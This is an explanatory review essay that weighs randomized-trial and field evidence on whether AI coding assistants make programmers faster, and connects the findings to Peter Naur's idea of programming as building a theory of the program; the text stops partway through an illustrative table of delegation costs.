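# Do AI Coding Assistants Make Programmers More Productive? The Evidence, and the Case for Mental Models and Planning

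## What is being measured and what the terms mean

AI coding assistants use large language models to help people write software. Some complete the line a programmer is typing. Others take a written request and change a whole program with little human help. Companies adopt them largely to make programmers more productive, and since 2022 researchers have tried to measure whether that happens.

Studies of AI coding assistants give conflicting results. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that freelance programmers needed 55.8% less time to write a small web server when they had an assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.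 *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three company trials and found that programmers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks a week. All three studies randomly assigned the tool to people or tasks, so careless design does not explain the differences.

One proposed explanation is that programming is mainly building an understanding of the software, so a tool that speeds up typing helps little when understanding is the slow part. But the studies also differ in which tools they tested and what they measured.

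### Three generations of tool

The first AI coding assistants were completion tools, which propose the next line or function in the editor for the programmer to accept or ignore. GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub developed with OpenAI, entered a technical preview in June 2021 and opened to the public in June 2022. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls it the first widely adopted assistant of this kind.

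Chat assistants spread after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer describes a problem or pastes in an error message, then copies the answer back into the program. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor, a rival editor, put the chat window inside the editor, where the model could read the surrounding code directly.

A coding agent reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps with little human input. The first attempts, in 2023, worked badly. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the best model of the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues. An agent called Devin reached 13.86% in March 2024 (*Comparing AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Agents entered everyday use in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code became widely available that May, and the same month GitHub released an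 agent that accepts an assigned task, works on a remote machine and returns a finished change. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for about 4% of the changes programmers save to GitHub, according to METR (2026). Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 225.8 million units of public GitHub work attributable to agents as of 1 December 2026, but the units differ in size, so the total gives only a sense of scale.

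Research lags behind the tools. Peng and colleagues tested Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its public release. The trials that Cui and colleagues pooled used the Copilot of 2022 and 2023. The programmers in the METR trial worked between February and June 2025, mostly with Cursor and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which gave them chat and an early agent. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 user surveys from 2023 to 2025 and found that ChatGPT and Copilot dominated and that analysis aimed at agents was missing. Results from 2022 are for a tool that proposed a few lines at a time, so they transfer poorly to one that edits twenty files on its own.

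### The mental model

A programmer's mental model is what they know about what a program should do, what it does, and why it is written that way. Suppose an online shop's program checks, just before it charges a card, whether it has already charged that order. An earlier step seems to rule this out, so the check looks redundant, and a newcomer tidying the code would delete it. A programmer who has worked on the shop for years would keep it, because she remembers that the bank's server sometimes takes the money but fails to reply. The program then tries again, and without the check it would charge the customer twice.

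The code does not record this. Such knowledge, which people on a project use but have not written down, is called tacit knowledge. The computer scientist Peter Naur called a programmer's understanding a theory of the program, and argued that this understanding can never be fully written down. An assistant that has only the code lacks this knowledge, just as the newcomer does.

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews at the bank BNY Mellon. One developer said that whoever wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails. A manager estimated that reading code takes 70–80% of the time and writing it 10–20%. If so, a tool that made writing instantaneous and did nothing else would save at most a fifth of the time. This is one person's rough guess about work on existing software. A programmer writing a small web server from scratch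 has hardly any old code to read, which is one reason to expect different results from different tasks.

### From a line of code to a release

Programmers on a shared project usually work on separate copies of the code, called branches, rather than editing the main copy directly. They save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, its author submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase. In code review, another programmer, often a more senior one, reads the change and approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, the team merges the change into the main copy, which it packages from time to time as a numbered release for users. Researchers have taken measurements at different stages of this process.

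Completion time, the time a person takes to finish a task fixed in advance, is the hardest measure to inflate. Peng and colleagues started the clock when a participant copied the starter code and stopped it at the first submission that passed all twelve automatic tests. This doesn't measure how good the code was beyond the tests, or how hard it would be to change later. Completion time can also suffer from a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks left in a study differ from those that dropped out. Peng and colleagues averaged the times of only those who finished, 35 of the 45 people with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. Agents bring a newer difficulty, since a programmer can leave one running and start something else. Hours per task mean little for someone like the developer described in *Vibe Coding* (2026), who runs about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase.

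Companies already record pull requests, commits and lines of code, so researchers can use these counts to follow thousands of people for months. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise such counts without raising productivity, if it writes wordier code or if programmers split the same work into more pieces. The risk grows when a count becomes a target. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. They found little sign that engineers had raised the count without real improvement. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise, and the added pull requests were larger, not smaller. However, the load on each reviewer doubled, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

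Software releases are the closest measure of what users receive, but the amount of code can grow much more than the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate that completion tools raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. All three figures cover the same tools and programmers, so a researcher could report that output more than tripled or rose modestly, depending on the measure. Release counts also have limits. Public data omit most of the software that companies build for internal use, new applications need time to find users, and the number of releases does not measure their quality.

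The last common method is to ask programmers. Their perceived speed-up, meaning how much faster they believe AI made them, can be too high or too low. Participants in the METR trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Peng's participants underestimated their gain in productivity, putting it at 35% on average. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate as the people who had used it. Satisfaction also differs from time saved. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the BNY Mellon engineers they surveyed were satisfied with Copilot, yet about 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34.

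### Two ways to isolate the effect of a tool

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool. Peng and colleagues randomized people, while Becker and colleagues randomized tasks so that every developer worked both with and without AI. Because chance assignment is unrelated to skill or enthusiasm, the two conditions differ on average only in the tool, and a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to it. But people do not always follow their assignment. At Microsoft, the largest employer to randomize individuals in the trials that Cui and colleagues pooled, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, and by April so many developers in the control group wanted the tool that the company ended the trial early. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing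 the difference in output by the difference in use, which estimates the effect on those who took up the offer. This correction makes the estimate less precise. Their 26% increase has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

When access to an assistant was not assigned at random, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopters with the change over the same period in those who have not yet adopted. If a programmer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 after adopting an assistant, while colleagues without one go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the tool is the remaining 2. Because people adopt at different times, researchers measure each person's change from their own starting month, which is called a staggered design. Comparing users directly with non-users would be badly misleading.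 In the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters already produced far more pull requests before they had the tools, and *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that firms which adopted early were already hiring more workers each month before Copilot launched. Difference-in-differences still assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else, which is false if people pick up an assistant just as a busy project begins. To guard against this, Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, which also avoids comparing adopters with people who use AI privately.

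### Putting results on one scale

Some researchers report the change in time per task and others report the change in the number of tasks completed, and the two percentages are not interchangeable. In the Copilot experiment, the task took an average of 71.17 minutes with AI and 160.89 minutes without it. The ratio of these times is 0.442, which means 55.8% less time per task. The number of tasks per hour is multiplied by the inverse of that ratio, 2.26, which is a 126% increase.

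| Result | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less | 2.26 times as many |
| Cui and colleagues, Copilot, 2022–2023 | about 21% less | 1.26 times as many |
| Becker and colleagues, early-2025 tools, measured | 19% more | 0.84 times as many |
| Becker and colleagues, developers' own estimate | 20% less | 1.25 times as many |

The row for Cui and colleagues converts in the other direction, from a weekly count to a time, and holds only if developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size. The published figures are 55.8% less time per task and 26% more pull requests per week, so the first gain looks about twice as large as the second. Measured in tasks per hour, the gains are 126% and 26%, a ratio of nearly five to one.

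"Faster" can mean less time per task or more tasks per hour, and the two give different percentages. Peng and colleagues write that the Copilot group finished 55.8% faster, meaning it took 55.8% less time. Many readers would take this to mean 1.558 times as many tasks an hour, which is only 36% less time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, while their figures are changes in time.

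### 187 measures of productivity

Studies of AI coding assistants mostly measure different things, so their numbers often cannot be reconciled. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on these assistants and found 187 different markers, their term for anything a study uses to gauge productivity or something related to it, from minutes per task to fatigue. A typical paper used about five. Even for completion time, some papers reported minutes, while others reported percentages, ratings on agreement scales or interview remarks. The reviewers judged that averaging effect sizes was infeasible, so they recorded only the direction of each result.

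Of 167 results from papers that set out to study productivity, 63% were positive. The share was 71.1% for findings based on developers' perceptions and 54.5% for those based on objective measures. Of the tendencies that authors described without a statistical test, 81.5% were positive, compared with 53.9% of tested results. Null results account for almost all of this second gap, rising from 6% of untested results to 32% of tested ones, while about 13% of both groups showed harm. Some of this increase is expected, since a small study can easily miss a real gain. Survey wording can instead obscure a null result, because a developer who disagrees that AI improves her productivity may mean that it changed nothing or that it made things worse, and the survey doesn't distinguish the two.

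Wittig and colleagues call their tests exploratory because the tests treat results as independent, though several often came from one paper. Counting only the direction of each result also gives a 2% gain the same weight as halving the time. Of the 45 papers, 34 observed programmers only once, which is too short for any loss of understanding to slow later work.

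## The case that AI assistants make programmers faster

The strongest evidence that AI coding assistants make programmers faster comes from randomized trials that companies ran between 2022 and 2024. The largest analysis covered 4,867 developers. The trials tested completion tools and simple chat features rather than coding agents, but both sides still cite them.

### Trials with a set task

The biggest gain comes from a 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues, who hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Most of those who finished were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan. They had six years of coding experience on average. Participants had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that took a file request as a line of text and returned either the file's contents or the right error code. It did not have to handle real network traffic. They started from a skeleton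 program and could read the tests their code had to pass. They were paid $160 if they finished within half an hour, and the pay fell in steps to $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. The control group could search the web as usual, but ChatGPT did not exist yet.

The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Copilot users would complete 1.27 times as many tasks an hour as the control group at the low end, and about nine times as many at the high end. The four slowest people, who each took more than 300 minutes, were all in the control group, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

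*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Google to test whether this result would carry over to company work. Starting from the web server task, the researchers looked for one closer to their colleagues' daily work. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 96 full-time Google engineers who were proficient in C++ and had been at the company for at least a year. Each engineer received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to turn it into a service that records messages from a fictional product. This meant reading unfamiliar code, searching Google's codebase, and updating the tests and build files as well as writing new code. Everyone was trained to use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and edited code in response to a written request. A randomly selected group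 then had to switch these features off.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The difference was significant (p = 0.038) in a test on the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people. The figure people usually quote, 21%, comes from a regression that accounts for seniority, hours spent coding and previous use of AI. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. The adjustment mattered because chance had put more heavy coders in the AI group (44% coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group), and heavy coders tended to finish sooner with or without AI. The Google result is therefore decent evidence of a modest gain, but it is not conclusive by itself.

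Most other experiments of the period also found a speedup. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week trial at the Australian bank ANZ in which about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python and were 42.3% faster with Copilot. Cui and colleagues mention one exception, a 2022 experiment by Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman that found no significant difference in completion time.

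*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 16 estimates from studies that compared programming with and without AI. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 puts the average programmer with AI ahead of about 63% of those without it. However, the results varied far more between studies than chance would produce, with a heterogeneity score of 99% out of a possible 100%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one team should expect.

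### Trials on ordinary work

Cui and colleagues analysed three field experiments that followed developers in their normal jobs for months. Microsoft's developers mostly maintained the company's own long-lived products. The participants at Accenture, a consulting company, worked in Southeast Asia, largely on software for clients. The third employer, a large electronics manufacturer that remains anonymous, gave everyone Copilot within two months but randomised which teams got it first.

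The table shows, for each company, the estimated effect of using Copilot on the number of pull requests a developer completed per week. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The last column gives each company's weight in the pooled result, which is greater for more precise estimates.

| Company | Developers analysed | Period of the experiment | Change in pull requests | 95% interval | Weight |
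|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | Jul–Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | Sept–Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% | 100% |

Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant on its own, and it accounts for almost two thirds of the average. The manufacturer had twice as many developers as Microsoft but contributed little, because its teams differed in access for only about six weeks. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When the paper appeared in *Management Science*, Cui and colleagues kept the estimate of 26% and added to the abstract that "results vary across experiments".

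The paper also reports an earlier experiment that Accenture started in April 2023 and abandoned after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among those who stayed, the estimated effect of the AI assistant was 39% fewer pull requests, but the standard error was 37 percentage points, so the drop could easily be noise. Including this experiment lowers the pooled gain from 26% to 21%, which is still statistically significant.

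The 26% gain applies to developers who started using Copilot because their company offered it. Cui and colleagues report in the published appendix that, in the months before the control groups at Microsoft and Accenture got access, developers who were offered Copilot completed 4.66% more pull requests, whether or not they used it. The standard error is 3.56 points, so this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is low partly because developers were slow to start using Copilot, especially at Microsoft. A manager who bought licences in 2022 and did nothing else might have seen a gain closer to 5% than to 26% in the first few months.

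The trials' results of 56%, 21% and 26% conflict less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap. The pooled interval of 6% to 46% more output converts, as before, to 6% to 32% less time per task. The Google interval runs from 3% more time to 40% less, and the web server interval from 21% to 89% less. All three include savings of 21% to 32%. The true effects may still have differed, since the trials involved different tools, people and tasks.

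### Trials since the arrival of agents

There is much less randomized evidence on coding agents. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reviewed the main productivity studies and noted that all of them had tested completion or chat. METR found that recruiting and keeping developers for randomized trials became harder during 2025 as more of them adopted agents.

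The newer experiments are small or short. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 76 participants had 25 minutes for a multi-step programming task. The groups with AI completed every step more often than those without, and all ten people who got everything right had AI. Participants with AI used 1.37 assistants on average, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one tool. Although they completed more of the task, they rated it slightly more mentally and physically demanding than the people without AI did.

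In one test, however, industrial robotics developers did worse with an AI agent than without one. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a first day of six tasks, each of which two developers attempted with an agent and two without. The developers with the agent finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, and those without finished 9 of 12. In one task with a 30-minute limit, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the other two needed 14 and 26 minutes. The developers' most frequent complaint was that the agent made errors. With so few people, one or two strong programmers working without the agent could account for much of this difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that newer tools help everywhere, especially in specialised work.

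A larger trial took place in India between 6 July and 8 August 2026. According to its registration, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, employees of a big IT services firm spent a day adding features to an internal application. The trial randomly assigned them to work without AI, with Copilot restricted to the small model Claude Haiku, or with Copilot and a choice of stronger Claude models. The application's source code had never been online, so the models could not have memorised it during training. Unlike the freelancers who wrote the web server, participants could not see the tests that graded their work. Comparing the two Copilot groups separates the benefit of a better model from the benefit of having an assistant at all.

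### Why newcomers and self-contained tasks might gain most

The toy web server suits an AI assistant almost perfectly. Its full requirements fit on one page, and no earlier decisions constrain the design. Web servers are also among the most common JavaScript programs, and Cui and colleagues point out that assistants do better on languages and tasks that appear often in their training data. The online shop from the previous section is much harder because its code does not record why it checks for an earlier payment.

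*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) concludes from the trials that gains are concentrated in well-defined tasks and among people who know less of the context. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly cites task complexity to explain why programmers were faster with AI in the web server trial, while experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with it in the METR trial. That may be right, but two trials cannot establish it. They also differed in the tools, the participants' experience, how they were paid and how well they knew the code, any of which could explain some of the gap.

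Newcomers might gain more because they have more to look up. A programmer who already knows how to read a file in JavaScript saves only some typing when Copilot suggests the line, while one who doesn't would otherwise have to find an example, understand it and adapt it. But experience can still help in using the tool. One participant in the experiment by Borg and colleagues, who had not written Java for 15 years, thought the task would have taken much longer without AI, but said 30 years of programming had made it possible to spot the assistant's poor suggestions and dead ends.

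The measurements favour newcomers, but less clearly than many summaries imply. In the web server trial, each additional year of experience reduced the estimated saving by about eight minutes, which just missed significance (p = 0.063). The ANZ trial found the largest benefits among people less proficient in Python. At Microsoft, where Cui and colleagues could see each developer's hire date and level, the gains in pull requests were:

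| Group at Microsoft | Less experienced half | More experienced half | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | +39% | +13% | 0.21 |
| Seniority of position | +40% | +7% | 0.13 |

Both gaps are large, but chance could fairly often produce either of them. An alternative calculation that does not give extra weight to the periods when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot finds statistically significant differences, but its individual estimates are less precise. Some of the gap may also come from how long people kept using the tool. Recent hires were more likely than veterans to adopt Copilot (82% against 72%) and to keep using it. A veteran who tried it for a week and gave up still counts as an adopter, which lowers the estimated gain for veterans.

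At Google, by contrast, more senior engineers seemed to gain more from AI, though the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71). Paradis and colleagues suggest that the AI could not yet make up for missing skill on a complex task. That explanation is plausible, but the difference may be due to chance.

"Newcomer" also means different things in these trials. The web server trial counted years of programming, ANZ measured skill in one language, and one of the Microsoft splits compared people whose time at the company was above or below a median of two to four years. Of these, time at the company comes closest to measuring how well someone knows the software. If veterans are fast because they have a mental model that newcomers lack, we would expect the pattern seen at Microsoft, because an assistant that completes lines would add little to what veterans already have. But senior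 people also spend less of their time coding, which would shrink their gain regardless of what they knew.

### Are the tasks too artificial?

An obvious objection to the web server trial is that nobody would have to use or maintain the code. Participants had a financial reason to stop as soon as the tests passed, and no reason to write code that a colleague could read. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a standard task to measure precisely, which meant not studying large collaborative projects. The Google task was more realistic, but it had to fit into three hours and had a definite solution, which real work often lacks.

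A more serious problem for the argument about mental models is that the participants in both trials had never seen the code before. They all started without a mental model of it, so neither trial could show whether a tool that speeds up newcomers to a codebase hinders the people who built it.

The field experiments are good evidence against the complaint that assistants help only with artificial tasks, because the benefit remained when developers did their own work. Most of the Microsoft developers were maintaining products that the company had sold for years. Cui and colleagues say it is unsurprising that their effect is smaller than in the laboratory, since assistants help less with some coding tasks and coding is only one part of the job. Realistic conditions seem to shrink the gain without removing it. However, the field experiments cannot separate the hours a developer spent on familiar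 code from the hours spent on something new, so they do not directly address the objection about mental models.

Another reply is that the tools have improved. In 2024, Paradis and colleagues expected the effects to grow as the models got better and developers learned to use them, but the METR trial the following year, which used newer tools, found a slowdown.

The results also call for some caution because the researchers had ties to the companies whose tools they tested. Three of the four people who ran the web server trial worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, and Google's team tested Google's own features. Paradis and colleagues list this as a limitation, explaining that the tools were not available to developers outside Google and that intellectual property constraints made it difficult to have an outside vendor run the study. Random assignment protects against many kinds of bias,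 but it does not stop a company from choosing a task that suits its product.

### Do more pull requests mean more work done?

The counts behind the percentages are small. The control group at Microsoft completed 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, so a 27% increase is about one extra pull request every four weeks. At Accenture the starting point was 0.13 a week, so an 18% increase is one extra in about ten months. The effect could disappear if a few developers began to divide their work into smaller pieces.

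Some of the extra activity may also have been trial and error. Commits rose by 14%, which was not significant, while builds, the attempts to turn code into a running program, rose by 38%. At Accenture, the number of builds almost doubled and their success rate fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues raise the possibility that developers there were accepting suggestions and then running them to see whether they worked, but find no such fall at Microsoft.

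The researchers defend pull requests as a measure of output because each company has its own conventions for how much work goes into one, and these change slowly. Unlike a line of code, a pull request also has to satisfy reviewers. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10% among Copilot users, while reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes did not increase significantly. This is some evidence against the idea that developers were simply submitting more and worse work. Later studies without random assignment found similar results. For example, LeadDev reports that organisations using Cursor's agent by default merged 39% more pull requests without having to fix or reverse changes at a higher rate.

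The amount of code is much easier to inflate. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, everyone in the first phase had to add the same feature to the same program. Nobody without AI added more than 660 lines, but four people with AI each added more than 2,000. One submission ran to 10,788 lines, about 90% of them explanatory comments, tests and a ready-made library for styling web pages. By lines of code, the person who submitted it was the most productive in the study, although the feature did no more than anyone else's.

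The best answer to the objection about counts is that the set-task trials measured completion time instead. Splitting the web server into smaller pieces would not have made anyone finish sooner. Completion time and pull requests have different weaknesses as measures, and both showed a gain, so the combined result is harder to dismiss than either would be alone. This evidence supports a modest speed-up for the tools of 2022 to 2024 under the conditions of these trials, but not a single figure for programmers in general. Wittig and colleagues also conclude that the literature gives no simple answer that holds in every context.

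### Does the next programmer pay for the speed?

Code written quickly can slow down other developers later if it is hard to follow or change. Borg and colleagues tested this between October 2024 and January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. Those who liked working with AI used it, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the others worked without it. In the second phase, new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, all without AI.

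In the first phase, the median time for AI users was 30.7% lower than for the others, and the researchers estimate that habitual users saved 55.9%. But participants had chosen whether to use AI, so these figures could partly reflect who the AI users were. The AI users did include more beginners in Java, which should if anything have slowed them down. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers largely replaced those people's recorded times with their own later estimates.

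In the second phase, a randomized trial, developers who inherited code written with AI needed a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without it. The difference was not close to statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The quality of the resulting code also did not differ significantly, as measured by a score that counts features known to make code hard to understand.

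The data don't settle whether AI-assisted code is just as easy to maintain. The researchers had planned for 128 people in this phase and got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an assumption made beforehand. With a neutral assumption, the probability that earlier AI use by a habitual user made the next developer faster was 76%. With a pessimistic one, it was 38–39%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption. The data do make a disastrous slowdown for the next developer unlikely, at least for a small program and a single round of changes.

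The developers in the second phase were new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it. The trial therefore measured how readable the code was, but could not measure whether the people who had used AI understood their own work less well. Their understanding can suffer even when the code is good. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

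## The case for building a mental model before coding

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that programmers should aim above all to build a theory of how running the program will solve the problem at hand, and that the code and documents are secondary. On this view, understanding is the main product of programming, so harm to a programmer's understanding matters even when an AI assistant produces working code.

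### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle distinguished intelligent activity from intellectual activity. Someone who fishes well or tells good jokes acts intelligently, because they notice their own lapses and learn from other people's examples, but they may be unable to explain how they do it. Someone with a theory can also explain what they do, justify it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

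Ryle denied that such abilities consist in following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need further rules for following the first ones well, and so on without end. Naur gave the example of Newton's mechanics, where a student who knows that force equals mass times acceleration does not have the theory until she also sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets and can recognise similar cases. Naur held that written criteria cannot capture this similarity, just as they cannot capture the similarity between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.

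According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things. She can explain how the program relates to the world. In the online shop, for example, she knows which lines deal with a bank that fails to reply. She can justify each part of the program, including the seemingly redundant check for an earlier payment. She can also respond well when someone asks for a change. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, she may see that each monthly payment, like an order, must be charged only once, and reuse the existing check instead of writing another.

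Naur was particularly concerned with changes to programs. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all work correctly. Some extend the design naturally, while others are patches that ignore it, and only someone who has the theory of the program can tell them apart. A program with enough patches becomes hard to change at all. Naur thought managers expect changes to be cheap because a program is text, and text is easy to edit. But that reasoning holds only if editing is the main cost. AI assistants have made the text much easier to produce, so his objection is more relevant now than when he made it.

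### Programs that changed hands

Naur's first example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler for a programming language, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The first group gave the second the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

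The second group finished its compiler successfully, but other programmers later took it over without help from the original authors. After about ten years, one of those authors learned that the original structure was still visible, but that various additions had made it useless.

The other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its maker adapted to each customer's equipment. The maker's programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Customers' own programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the maker, yet they regularly had problems that the maker's programmers could easily solve.

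*The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995) reports something similar. Frederick Brooks, who had worked on IBM's Operating System/360, had seen about half a dozen software projects move from one laboratory to another, and none of the moves succeeded. Each new team in effect started over, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and a few people from the old team. However, Brooks blamed the break-up of a close-knit team, not the loss of a theory. The presence of some of the original people also fits slightly awkwardly with Naur's view that newcomers could learn a theory by working alongside people who had it.

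These are stories from experienced people, not controlled comparisons. They are good evidence that handing over a large program is difficult even with good documents, but they don't establish why.

### Can documents carry the theory?

Naur went much further, calling it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from documents alone. He considered a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. In his view, newcomers need to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student needs a teacher. If nobody is left to teach them, he thought they should usually discard the old code and solve the problem again from scratch.

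His reason is that nobody can foresee every change people will want, so a reader of the documentation has to judge which existing part of the program a new demand resembles. If no set of rules captures that judgement, a longer document will not supply it.

The compiler story does not quite support this, because the documentation discussed at length the facilities that the second group overlooked. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics infers that the group had the information but did not know which parts mattered. If so, better-organised documents might have helped, for example by showing how to add a typical feature. Al Sweigart, who writes programming books, also rejects the claim of impossibility in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (2025). He thinks documentation usually fails because companies neglect it once the software works, and points out that people do understand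 programs from the code alone, though slowly.

The computer scientists David Parnas and Paul Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), were also more hopeful about documents. They thought most documents were poor because people wrote them as an afterthought, when they were so used to the system that they took its main decisions for granted. Such documents record small details, and newcomers can't understand them. Parnas and Clements wanted programmers to rely on the documents while building the system, and to record every design they had considered and rejected, with the reasons. Their example was the software requirements document for the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and programmers used it to describe what a change could and could not affect.

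Sweigart gives good reasons to doubt Naur's claim that a theory can't be rebuilt, as do Parnas and Clements. But Naur's view still applies to AI assistants if passing on a theory is merely slow and unreliable, because a programmer has to weigh the delay and risk of error whenever she hands work to an assistant.

### Why delegation might slow an expert

John Whiles, in *AI slows down open source developers. Peter Naur can teach us why* (2025), used this idea to explain why developers in the METR trial took 19% longer with AI. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so they had rich mental models of them. The AI had no real access to those mental models. A developer could describe parts of hers in writing, but Whiles thought this was slow and would always lose something. Developers who handed work to the AI therefore gave up the advantage that had made them fast.

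Whiles compares it to leaving a babysitter to put a baby to bed. The parents tell the babysitter to give the baby milk, put it down and not respond if it cries. They come home to find that the babysitter has taken the crying baby for a walk to see some frogs. When this happens between people, they can see that there was a misunderstanding and correct it. Whiles thought that was essentially impossible with the assistants of 2025. In his view, they never challenged an instruction or asked what it meant, could not really learn, and could not treat one statement as more important than another.

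The claim that assistants never ask questions is out of date. In a plan mode, an agent proposes a plan for a person to revise before the agent edits anything, which can expose a misunderstanding early. The argument also has a gap, because an agent needs to know only what is relevant to its task, not everything an expert knows about the program, just as the babysitter did not need to know everything the parents knew about their child. Naur would reply that deciding what is relevant takes an understanding of the whole program, and the expert may not think to mention the bank's unreliable server until she sees code that doesn't allow for it. How often such omissions happen, and how much trouble they cause, depends on the task.

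Whiles expected AI to help some developers rather than slow them down, though he admitted that he had no data. Many developers work on what Naur would call dead programs, whose authors left long ago, and many employers care more about quick changes that mostly work than about understanding. Whiles thought an assistant would help in these jobs because it can read an unfamiliar codebase faster than any person.

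He worried that these developers would never build a mental model. He agreed that asking an assistant questions about a codebase might help people understand it, but thought that generating code ten times faster than a normal developer almost certainly would not. He recommended that people who expect to stay with a project write some of the code themselves. Later writers have used the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it for their work.

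### When delegation saves time

Whiles's argument depends on how several amounts of time compare. Delegating a task to an assistant saves the programmer time only if

specifying + waiting + checking + expected repair < writing the code oneself.

Expected repair is the chance that the result needs fixing multiplied by the time the fix would take. The right-hand side has to include all the work of doing the job by hand, such as reading the existing code, testing the new code and correcting one's own mistakes.

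Suppose the online shop wants to let customers try a second card when a payment fails. The expert has maintained the shop for years, and the newcomer joined last week. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Minutes | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 15 | 10 |
| Waiting | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 12 | 30 |
| Expected repair | 40% × 30 = 12 | 50% × 70 = 35 |
| **Total with an agent** | **44** | **80** |
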